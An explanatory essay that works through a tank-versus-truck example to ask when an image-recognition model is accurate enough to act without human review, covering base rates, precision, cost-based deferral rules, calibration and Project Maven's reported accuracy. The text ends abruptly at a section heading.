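# When a Recognition Model Is Accurate Enough to Act Without Human Oversight

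## What does a recognition model do, and what counts as acting without oversight?

A recognition model is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, medical scans or frames of video, into classes. Its developers choose the classes, which might be benign and malignant tumours, or military tanks and civilian trucks. Such a model can do far better than guessing and still make many mistakes, and nobody can tell in advance which images it will get wrong. People then have to check every label, which takes up much of the time the model was meant to save. How accurate does a model have to be before its labels can take effect without that check?

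Suppose drones deliver 10,000 images a day, each showing one vehicle. Of these, 500 show a tank and 9,500 show a truck. A model labels every image "tank" or "truck", and the label determines whether an action follows.

### How an image becomes a label

Software has to find a vehicle in a picture before it can label it. Detectors of the widely used YOLO family do both in one pass, drawing a box around each object and attaching a probability for each class. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of off-the-shelf detectors on new footage of people and vehicles from France and Norway. All eight had difficulty with small objects seen from the air. A tank that the detector misses never gets a label, so the 10,000 images in the example cover only vehicles that a detector has already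 found and cut out.

A network then turns the cut-out into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position in a space of many dimensions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) used a CLIP-type model, which places pictures and phrases in the same space so that a picture lands near the words that describe it. To classify a vehicle, one can embed the class names too and choose the closest, without first training the model on tanks. The embedding covers the whole picture, so although the largest object usually dominates, trees, snow and smoke also affect the numbers.

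With only two classes, one score is enough, measuring how much more the image resembles a tank than a truck. In the example, truck scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 0, tank scores follow one with mean 2.56, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some trucks get scores typical of tanks, but a randomly chosen tank scores higher than a randomly chosen truck about 96% of the time.

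It can be hard to guess which trucks a network will mistake for military ones. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes a network that tended to make this mistake with civilian trucks that had dark cabs or towed long green loads that looked a little like missiles. Those errors make sense to a person, but this network and a conventional one also both mistook a fire truck and a truck with a red cab for military vehicles. The paper tentatively suggests that the networks learned to associate red with the military class because some training pictures showed tanks and artillery firing with a bright red flame. If that is right, the error came from a pattern in the training pictures that no one had thought to check for.

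A cut-off turns a score into a label. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from its machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A cut-off of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a cut-off of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the cut-off means fewer false alarms but more misses. In the tank example, if the cut-off is 1.28, halfway between the two means, 90% of tanks score above it and 90% of trucks score below it.

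### The four outcomes

Each image now ends up in one of four places.

| | Really a tank | Really a truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's label: tank** | 450 (found) | 950 (false alarms) | 1,400 |
| **Model's label: truck** | 50 (missed) | 8,550 (cleared) | 8,600 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real tanks that the model finds, 450 out of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of trucks that it correctly leaves unflagged, 8,550 out of 9,500, also 90%. Both are calculated down the columns of the table, so they start from what the vehicle really is. An analyst looking at a new image has only the model's label and wants to know how far to trust it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about patients in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*: sensitivity starts from an outcome that was unknown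 when the model ran, whereas precision starts from the model's output.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. Here, 450 of the 1,400 vehicles flagged as tanks are tanks, a precision of about 32%, and roughly two-thirds are trucks.

A model that is right about 90% of tanks and 90% of trucks can still be wrong about most of the things it calls tanks, because of the base rate, meaning how common the sought class is among the cases the model sees. Trucks outnumber tanks by nineteen to one here, so the tenth of trucks that the model mistakes for tanks is more than twice as many vehicles as the nine-tenths of tanks it correctly identifies. If the same model saw 5,000 tanks and 5,000 trucks, its precision would rise to 90%.

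ADNEX, a real medical model, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Van Calster and colleagues examine its results for 894 women. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones. Its specificity was only 64%, far worse than the tank model's, but its precision was still 72% because nearly half the women had cancer.

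The base rate also governs what a single score means. At any score *x*, the odds that the vehicle is a tank are the ratio of the heights of the two curves at that point, multiplied by the ratio of tanks to trucks (1 to 19). For the two curves in the example this works out to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.56x - 6.22$$

where *p* is the probability of a tank. At the cut-off of 1.28 the curves are equally high, so only the base rate counts, and *p* is 5%. An image has to score 2.43 before it is as likely to be a tank as a truck, and 3.29 before the probability reaches 90%. When a model reports probabilities of this kind and they match what actually happens, so that about 90% of the cases scored 90% turn out to be tanks, the model is calibrated. Someone who reads "above the cut-off" as "probably a tank" will be wrong about most of the vehicles just above it.

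### Why accuracy says little

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly. In the example, the model labels 450 plus 8,550 cases correctly, which is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. A program that answers "truck" every time without looking at the image scores 95%.

Meteorologists ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes by district in the spring of 1884 and published results in which 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because only 51 tornadoes had occurred. Finley had predicted 28 of them, missed 23, and raised 72 false alarms.

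Gilbert asked how many of Finley's hits luck would explain. Someone who issued 100 tornado warnings at random over those 2,803 occasions could expect to hit about two tornadoes. Finley hit 28, so his forecasts had some value, and Gilbert didn't conclude otherwise. The same check works for the tank model. If someone flagged 1,400 of the 10,000 images at random, about 70 of them would show tanks, compared with the model's 450. The random guesser's accuracy would be about 82%.

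A model is "better than chance" if it is more accurate than guessing without looking at the image. The accuracy of such guessing, called the chance level, depends on how common each class is and on how one guesses. With equal numbers of tanks and trucks, it is 50%. With one tank for every nineteen trucks, always guessing "truck" is 95% accurate. The tank model is less accurate than that, even though it can clearly distinguish tanks from trucks fairly well.

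A developer could easily raise the model's accuracy by moving the cut-off. Accuracy peaks at 97% when the cut-off is at a score of 2.43, where a tank and a truck are equally likely. That is higher than the accuracy of the program that always answers "truck". False alarms drop from 950 to about 72, but the model now misses about 224 of the 500 tanks, up from 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed tank is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy counts the two as equal. In medicine they almost never are, as Van Calster and colleagues note. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right? (2026)*, which discusses models that look for the cells involved in the blood cancer myeloma, warns that when a class is rare, high accuracy can let a clinically dangerous model pass its evaluation.

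Any such percentage also describes performance on a particular set of images, so a model has no single accuracy. Alblas and colleagues ran one model, unchanged, on 289 vehicles cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. They link the differences to video quality.

### Four ways to arrange the checking

A model acts alone on a case when its label takes effect without a person looking at that case first. The same model can act alone in one job and not in another, depending on how people use it. For example, the vision models in Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, mark possible targets in live drone and satellite video with a yellow box. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, human analysts remain responsible for reviewing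 and validating the labels. A wrong label matters less in tasks such as counting vehicles, which according to CSIS can be largely automated.

There are roughly four arrangements. In the first, a person checks all 10,000 images, and the model's label is a suggestion.

In the second, a person checks some cases and the model decides the rest. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use two cut-offs instead of one. The model automatically gives one label to cases that score below the lower cut-off and the other label to cases that score above the upper one, and people decide the uncertain cases in between. In a simpler version, people check only what the model flags. In the tank example, they review 1,400 images instead of 10,000 and check every suspected tank before anyone fires at it. This is only partial human oversight,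 because the model acts alone on the other 8,600 images, which include 50 tanks that nobody sees.

In the third arrangement, labels take effect by default, and a person watches the system and can step in. In the fourth, nobody checks.

Writers on weapons usually classify these setups by the human's position relative to a "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the standard definitions. With a human *in* the loop, a robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it needs no human input. Human Rights Watch adds that if supervision is limited enough, the human is effectively out of the loop. By that standard, an operator who has two seconds to object to each of several hundred labels is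 effectively out of the loop.

A second weakness of the vocabulary is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on what the loop is taken to cover. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, where the driver sets the speed and the car brakes and accelerates by itself to keep its distance. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but merely on it if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the term altogether. For a recognition model, a less drastic remedy is to draw the loop around the single image and ask whether a person looked at it before the label took effect. By that test, the third and fourth arrangements both count as acting alone. The watcher in the third may still be very useful for stopping a run of errors, but can't be relied on to catch each one.

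How much checking a task needs depends on what follows from a wrong label and whether anyone can undo it. If a model labels a truck as a tank in a vehicle count, someone can correct the count the next morning, but no one can undo a missile strike on the truck. Labels that only trigger another step, such as sending a second drone for a closer look, fall between these cases. An error there wastes a flight, but the next image may correct it.

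The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. This allows a model to act alone while a person supervises. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

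## Why can a model that beats chance still leave people checking every image?

A weaker model than the one in the running example might correctly label 60% of 5,000 tanks and 60% of 5,000 trucks. Tossing a coin for each image would rarely produce more than 5,150 correct answers, so the model's 6,000 clearly beats chance. But its other 4,000 labels are wrong, and nothing marks which ones. Of the 5,000 images it labels "tank", 3,000 show tanks and 2,000 show trucks, so the label raises the probability of a tank from 50% to 60%. Anyone who needs to know what a particular image shows still has to look at it.

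A model's confidence scores can help people pick out doubtful labels only if the scores are lower for the labels it gets wrong. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. Checking only its low-confidence labels would probably have caught few of the errors.

### When checking is quicker than starting again

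Suppose an analyst takes 30 seconds to identify a vehicle without help. To check a model's label, the analyst looks at the same picture and answers much the same question. If that also takes 30 seconds, the label saves no time, whether the model is right 60% or 95% of the time. The model saves time only when checking a label is quicker than labelling from scratch, or when people can safely skip some images.

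Checking often is quicker. Searching a wide satellite picture for vehicles can take minutes, and confirming what is inside a box that the software has already drawn may take seconds. But when there are dozens of possible classes, an analyst who rejects a label has to begin again, and that time counts too. If labelling afresh takes *t* seconds, checking takes *c* seconds and the model is right a fraction *a* of the time, the average image takes *c* + (1 − *a*)*t* seconds with the model's help. That is less than *t* only if

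$$c < a\,t$$

At 90% accuracy, a check saves time only if it takes less than 27 of the original 30 seconds. The limit falls to 18 seconds at 60% accuracy and 9 seconds at 30%. With only two classes, any check shorter than 30 seconds saves time, because an analyst who rejects "tank" already knows the answer is "truck".

### The hours in the running example

In the example, the vehicles are already cut out and there are only two classes, so it is reasonable to assume that a check takes the full 30 seconds. Any saving then has to come from images that nobody looks at. With 500 tanks among 10,000 images and a model that is right about 90% of each class, the work divides like this:

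| Images to review | Number | Hours | Tanks among them | Looking time per tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 10,000 | 83.3 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| **Flagged as tanks** | 1,400 | 11.7 | 450 | 93 seconds |
| **Not flagged** | 8,600 | 71.7 | 50 | 86 minutes |

If only false alarms matter, people only need to review the images the model flags. Suppose a flag can lead to a missile strike, and the commander only cares about not hitting a truck. Analysts who make no mistakes will remove all 950 false alarms in 11.7 hours, which is 86% less work than checking every image.

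Now suppose a supply convoy is about to drive through the area and the commander wants to know about every tank. The 50 missed tanks are somewhere among the 8,600 unflagged images, one in every 172, and the model doesn't distinguish them from trucks. Finding them all takes another 71.7 hours, which brings the total back to 83.3, the same as with no model. Analysts who check a random half of the unflagged images will spend about 36 hours and still miss about 25 of the 50 tanks.

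The 60% model does worse on the same mix. It flags 4,100 images, of which 3,800 show trucks, and reviewing them takes 34.2 hours. About one in 30 of the images it clears shows a tank, compared with one in 20 in the full mix. People who skipped the cleared images would miss 200 tanks, or 40% of the total.

### What a weak model is still good for

A model whose individual labels can't be trusted can still rank the images usefully. If analysts work from the highest score to the lowest, checking every image takes as long as before, but they find most of the tanks early. In the example, 348 images score above 2.43. Analysts can review them in 2.9 hours and find 276 tanks, compared with about 17 if they spent the same time on images in random order. Even the 60% model helps if its scores follow two bell curves like those of the better model, only closer together. Its top 1,400 images would then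 contain about 136 tanks, nearly twice the 70 expected in a random 1,400.

When analysts review images in order of score, a bad score only delays an image, provided that they reach the end of the queue. If they regularly run out of time, the lowest-scoring images go unseen every day, and the model's scores alone in effect determine the outcome of those cases.

Weak models can also be used to estimate how many images show tanks, without identifying which ones. If a model flags 90% of tanks and 10% of trucks, and it flags 1,400 of 10,000 images, the number of tanks *T* must satisfy 0.9*T* + 0.1(10,000 − *T*) = 1,400, which gives 500. The same method works in theory for the 60% model, but small errors in the assumed rates change its estimate much more. If that model's specificity slips from 60% to 59% without anyone noticing, the estimate rises from 500 tanks to 975. The same slip of one percentage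 point in the better model raises its estimate to only about 619.

### Project Maven's record

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to run image recognition over drone video, and the Maven Smart System later grew out of it. The project was meant to help analysts who were struggling. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot. Much of what the public knows about how well the models worked comes from a 2026 book on the project by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

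Project Maven's team sent its first models to Somalia in 2017, and they worked badly at first. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it detected far too many things. The analysts soon stopped using it. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and, the next year in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

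The project then sent someone familiar with watching drone video to sit with the analysts and adjust how they used the software. During a live raid, a model picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the model's detections were wrong. A model can be useful as a second check even when most of its alerts are false, as long as people can dismiss the false ones quickly and still watch the video themselves.

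The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%, Air Force Times reports. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg article, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that the training data came mostly from deserts. If the task was to name objects from a long list, the earlier formula applies, so checking Maven's answer would save time only if it took less than 60% as long as identifying the object from scratch, or less than 30% as long in bad weather.

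Terrain made as much difference as weather. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30% and began to recover only after the suppliers retrained the models on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv.

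These percentages are hard to interpret. Accuracy doesn't really apply to software that scans open country, because nobody can count the rocks and bushes it rightly ignored. Kraus's "more than half wrong" describes precision, since it refers to the share of the model's flags that were wrong. The 60% seems closer to sensitivity, but neither summary of the Bloomberg article gives the number of images, the object types or how false alarms were treated. Sensitivity also doesn't determine precision, so a model that finds 60% of the tanks could have a precision of 90% or 9%.

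Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to the review of Manson's book. At that rate, an area of ten kilometres by ten would produce 1,000 false detections, and a person who spent 30 seconds dismissing each one would need more than eight hours. For comparison, on its busiest day the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help.

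The comparison with people is uncertain too. The Maven team struggled to say whether the models were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no measurements of human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software could search far more ground than any person and pass on what it found for someone to verify. The 84% figure shows that somebody did measure the analysts at some point, and it means that people checking Maven's labels would have made many mistakes too.

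All these numbers describe models from 2024 or earlier, and suppliers have had time to improve them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists several objectives that Maven has helped military commands with, including improving the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The page gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether the models have reached that level.

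Manson's 2026 account is less favourable. Maven's developers have collected an enormous number of images of Chinese ships and shown the top US general a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy at sea is still not "where anyone would want it to be", and on a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an extract from the book, Manson calls military AI "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the US military is still discovering.

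In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That counts against the broad claim that AI makes war more precise. But it doesn't measure how often the models mislabelled images, because the result of a strike also depends on the intelligence behind it, the choice of weapon and the commander's judgement.

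### More images than people

The military kept using models with these error rates partly because, without them, often nobody would have looked at the images at all. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and no one reviewed the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At 230 working days a year, keeping up with Maxar's images alone would take nearly 20,000 analysts on duty every day. NGA expects the volume of such data to roughly triple over five to ten years.

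Image recognition has eased the problem. It helped NGA's analysts get through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. But it also produces detections that themselves need checking. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, spoke of "millions of detects" a day in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. If each took 30 seconds to check, a million would take 8,333 hours, or more than a thousand eight-hour shifts. People can't review that many, so the agency is using AI to sift the detections too.

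Official figures for Maven's success mostly measure speed and scale. An NGA official told Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. Whitworth reported that 20 people using Maven had matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, and that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision. They might not use that time to look, since one officer described approving Maven's detections in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September 2026. That is good evidence that people find the platform useful,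 but it also combines data from many sources, so its popularity is weak evidence of how often its labels are right.

In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues that the US still relies too heavily on people to analyse images. Pierson is a former director for analysis at NGA, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, hosts the paper but notes that the views are Pierson's own. In Pierson's account, the technology is mature and the obstacles are mostly institutional. Analysts are trained to interpret images by hand and answer personally for their conclusions. Secrecy rules keep developers from the data they need to retrain models, and agencies often hold software to a higher standard than they hold people. Pierson wants software to search every image first, and anyone who scans manually instead to have to justify the exception. People would still interpret the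 results and make the decisions.

The evidence supports only part of Pierson's argument. Pierson cites Ukraine as proof that image recognition works at a meaningful scale, and Maven did help there, but only after retraining, and with those ten false detections per square kilometre. Some of the caution Pierson wants to overcome is also justified. An analyst who must not miss a tank has to look at the 8,600 unflagged images whatever the agency's culture, and Pierson concedes that the caution is a form of risk management.

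Automatic search is most useful when analysts don't have time to look at every image. Suppose the analysts in the example have 16.7 hours a day, enough for 2,000 images. Without the model, they will look at a fifth of the images and find about 100 of the 500 tanks. If they look at the flagged images first, they will find 450 tanks, miss 50, and have five hours left.

Some jobs also require more specific labels than others. Pierson points out that for general analysis it is often enough to identify something as a tank or a truck. Targeting may require distinguishing one Russian tank model from another, such as a T-72 from a T-90. For that, developers need detailed labels, which they must keep updating as the enemy modifies and disguises its equipment. A model that is good enough to show analysts where to look may therefore be far from good enough to choose a target.

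## Which images can the model decide alone, given what each mistake costs?

An analyst who skips an image saves 30 seconds, but if the model's label is wrong, nobody corrects it. Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on how likely the model is to be wrong about that image and how serious the mistake would be. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, studied this choice for machines such as optical page readers, which could reject a character and leave it for a person to inspect. Under the rule in Chow's 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the machine should hand over a case when the expected cost of its mistake is higher than the cost of a review.

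To apply the rule to the tanks and trucks, someone has to choose the costs. Suppose one review costs 1, a missed tank costs 200 and a truck treated as a tank costs 1,000. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the probability that an image shows a tank is *p*, there are three options:

- The model says "truck" alone, at an expected cost of 200*p*.
- The model says "tank" alone, at an expected cost of 1,000(1 − *p*).
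- A person looks, at a cost of 1.

Saying "truck" alone is cheaper than a review if 200*p* is less than 1, which means a probability below 0.5%. Saying "tank" alone is cheaper if the probability is above 99.9%. With a review cost *c*, a cost *M* for a missed tank and a cost *F* for a false alarm, people should review every image for which

$$\frac{c}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{F}$$

Chow gave every mistake the same cost, so the two cut-offs were equally strict. With equal costs and two classes, human review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as a mistake, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

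### The rule on a day's images

In the running example, the lower cut-off is a score of 0.36, where the probability of a tank is 0.5%, and the upper cut-off is a score of 5.13, where it is 99.9%. The model clears the roughly 6,100 images below the lower cut-off as trucks, though about 7 of them show tanks. Only two or three tanks and almost no trucks score above the upper cut-off. People review the remaining 3,900 or so images, which takes them 32.5 hours.

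The model decides 61% of cases alone, a share called its coverage. Letting a model decide some cases and hand over the rest is known as selective classification. Researchers judge it by coverage together with the error among accepted cases, which is the share of wrong labels among the cases the model decides alone. Here that error is 7 in about 6,100, or 0.11%. Both measures are needed because a model can reach a tiny error rate by handing over nearly every case, or full coverage by handing over none.

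The table compares the rule with four alternatives, using the cheapest cut-offs that each one allows.

| Policy | Coverage | Hours of review | Tanks missed | Error among accepted cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People review everything** | 0% | 83.3 | 0 | none accepted | 10,000 |
| **At most one missed tank a day** | 36% | 53.6 | 1 | 0.03% | 6,600 |
| **Lowest total cost** | 61% | 32.5 | 7 | 0.11% | 5,300 |
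| **Time for only 2,000 reviews** | 80% | 16.7 | 29 | 0.36% | 7,800 |
| **No review** | 100% | 0 | 346 | 3.6% | 79,700 |

In the last row, the model also treats about 11 trucks as tanks. It misses so many tanks because no human reviews uncertain images, so to limit such mistakes it labels an image "tank" only when the probability is at least 83%.

The first 2,000 reviews cut the total cost by about 72,000, while the next 1,900 cut it by about 2,500. Muric and Minton found similar diminishing returns in simulations with 10,000 cases, also assuming perfect reviewers. They note that if all mistakes cost the same, reviewers with limited time should start with the cases closest to a probability of 50%. With the costs used here, reviewers should start near 83%, where either label has the same expected loss of about 167.

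At these costs, using the model with the wrong cut-off can be worse than having no model at all. This is true of the first section's arrangement, in which people checked only the 1,400 images that scored above 1.28. The reviews cost 1,400 and the 50 missed tanks cost 10,000, for a total of 11,400.

Handing cases over is worthwhile only while the cost of each review stays below a break-even value. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) derive this value by dividing the cost of the mistakes that review prevents by the share of cases reviewed. In the tank example, with the two cut-offs unchanged, it is about 20. Handing over those 3,900 images would therefore still have a lower total cost than automating everything if each review took nearly ten minutes instead of 30 seconds.

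### When can the model decide everything?

Some organisations have to choose between full review and full automation, perhaps because the images arrive too fast to sort into two streams. Suppose the model is wrong at a rate *e*<sub>M</sub>, the reviewer is wrong at a rate *e*<sub>H</sub>, and each mistake costs *L*. Automating everything costs *e*<sub>M</sub>*L* per image. Reviewing everything costs *c* + *e*<sub>H</sub>*L*. Automation is cheaper if

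$$e_M - e_H < \frac{c}{L}$$

The model's error rate may therefore exceed the reviewer's by at most the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs as much as 200 reviews, the allowance is half a percentage point, so if analysts mislabel 2% of images, the model can mislabel up to 2.5%. If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the allowance is a tenth of a percentage point. Lonkar (2026) derives the same condition for a single item, such as one amount on an invoice, in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*.

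The two kinds of mistake in the tank example have different costs, so it is easier to compare total costs. Reviewing every image costs 10,000. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, full automation at least breaks even when the model's only mistakes are up to 50 missed tanks, or up to 10 trucks mistaken for tanks. The model from the first section, which classifies about 90% of each class correctly, makes far too many mistakes to break even. It would break even if the two bell curves were far enough apart for it to classify about 99.3% of each class correctly at the midpoint cut-off. At the cut-off with the lowest total cost, it would then miss about 32 tanks and mistake three or four trucks for tanks.

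But reaching the break-even point is a poor reason to remove the reviewers, because full automation is then only as good as full review, and a mixture of the two is far better than either. With the two cut-offs, the same improved model would send only about 400 images a day to people, which takes 3.3 hours to review, and the total cost would fall from nearly 10,000 to about 600.

### Three standards for "accurate enough"

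The standard so far has been the lowest total cost, which lets people weigh different kinds of mistake against each other and against working time. Its weakness when people may die is that someone has to measure deaths on the same scale as other mistakes and working time.

At 30 seconds per review, a cost of 1,000 makes mistaking a truck for a tank as bad as losing about eight hours of an analyst's time. If the mistake means a missile strike on a civilian driver, few people would accept that figure, and many would object to any figure. But the figure hardly matters in this example. If it rises from 1,000 to a million, the model never labels an image "tank" without human review, and people review two or three more images a day. A commander could forbid the model to use that label without review, and would not have to decide what a driver's life is worth.

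It is harder to avoid choosing a weight for a missed tank, because that weight determines how many images people can skip. With a weight of 100, the model clears about 7,000 images and misses 14 tanks. With a weight of 400, it clears about 5,100 and misses 3 tanks. A fourfold disagreement about the weight would therefore change the human workload by roughly 16 hours a day.

One reply to the objection is to limit the number of mistakes instead of putting a number on how bad each one is. The commander might decide that the model can miss at most one tank a day on average, and the analysts then look for the cut-off that meets this limit while handing over the fewest images. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) develop methods for this in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*. They choose a target error rate first and then minimise the number of cases handed over. The target can be lower than any classifier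 could reach if it had to label every case, because the classes overlap and some errors are unavoidable unless cases are handed over.

Lonkar also favours caps for software that reads financial documents. Each critical mistake gets its own cap, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. Lonkar proves that with any weighted average of several quality measures, one system can score higher than another overall while being worse on the measure that matters most. For example, a program that reads every word of an invoice correctly but turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 might have an excellent average. Lonkar advises using monetary losses only where evidence supports them, and otherwise grouping mistakes by severity and reporting how often they happen.

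A cap on missed tanks implies how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid missing one. To meet the cap of one missed tank, analysts have to review images with a tank probability as low as 0.09%. At that threshold, they look at about 1,140 images to find one more tank, so whoever sets the cap is acting as if missing a tank were as bad as doing about 1,140 reviews. Chow proved more generally that, along the best possible trade-off between errors and handovers, the slope at any point equals the weight given to a handover divided by the weight given to an error.

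A commander who keeps the same cap when the model changes isn't applying a fixed value to each missed tank, because with the 99.3% model the cap would imply that avoiding one is worth only about 156 reviews. The commander may have reasons unrelated to analysts' time, for example that a convoy can survive one surprise but not three. Still, any cap above zero accepts some missed tanks to save work, so it is sensible to calculate how many reviews the cap implies each one is worth and ask whether anyone would defend that number.

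The remaining standard is that the model should be no worse than a human. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that might use AI-written radiology reports only when their error rate is comparable to that of experts. This standard avoids the need to set prices or arbitrary caps. It is equivalent to leaving the review cost out of the break-even formula, so the model is allowed no extra errors for saving time. When mistakes are very expensive, that allowance would be tiny anyway, so the human standard and the cost standard nearly agree.

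Judging a model against human accuracy has two weaknesses. It assumes that human accuracy is good enough, so if analysts are right 84% of the time, as in the Maven figures, a model could meet the standard while mislabeling about one image in six. The comparison can also overstate the model's advantage. Suppose analysts mislabel 2% of all images and the model mislabels 0.11% of the images it accepts. Those are the easier images, and analysts might also mislabel far fewer than 2% of them. A fair test has to compare the model and the analysts on the same images.

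For tanks and trucks, the most defensible choice is to cap the rate of each serious mistake separately and use the cost calculation to check whether the caps are sensible. Human performance is useful evidence of what mistake rate is achievable, but it can't show that the rate is tolerable.

### Making the scores trustworthy

The two cut-offs only work if images the model reports at 0.5% really have a 0.5% chance of showing a tank. Suppose the model is overconfident, and its log-odds (the quantity on the left of the formula in the first section) are all 1.5 times as far from zero as they should be. It then reports 0.5% for images that really have a 2.9% chance of showing a tank. With the same cut-offs, it clears about 8,100 images instead of 6,100 and misses 33 tanks instead of 7. These changes come entirely from the wrong probabilities, because the model still ranks the images as well as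 before.

Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, name two common corrections. Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one number, chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled images as well as possible. In the overconfident example, dividing by 1.5 would fully correct the probabilities. Isotonic regression sorts the labelled images by score and fits a step function that never decreases, where the height of each step is the share of tanks among the images with those scores. It can correct more complicated distortions but needs more data. Neither helps if the model gives some tanks lower scores than most trucks, because neither can reverse the order of the scores.

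Lonkar recommends measuring calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Expected calibration error, another common measure, groups cases by score, compares each group's average score with the share that turned out right, and averages the gaps. The result depends on how the cases are grouped, and it can look good even when the scores are badly wrong for one type of case. Lonkar therefore wants calibration reported separately for each document type and severity level. For the tank model, the lowest scores matter most, and distinguishing a true probability of 0.5% from 1% takes thousands of labelled images.

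A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. A model that gives every image a 5% chance of showing a tank is perfectly calibrated on this stream, since 5% of the images show tanks, but under the cost rule it would never decide any image alone.

Instead of relying on the model's stated probability, Sikar and colleagues measure how far the network's full list of class probabilities lies from the average list for correct answers in the chosen class. They accept an answer only if its list is closer to that average than the list for any wrong answer they have seen. They tested this on handwritten digits and on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with networks that were already 98% to 99% accurate. Because the limit is set by one unusual mistake, a later mistake may be closer still and be accepted.

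### Handing over only what people can do better

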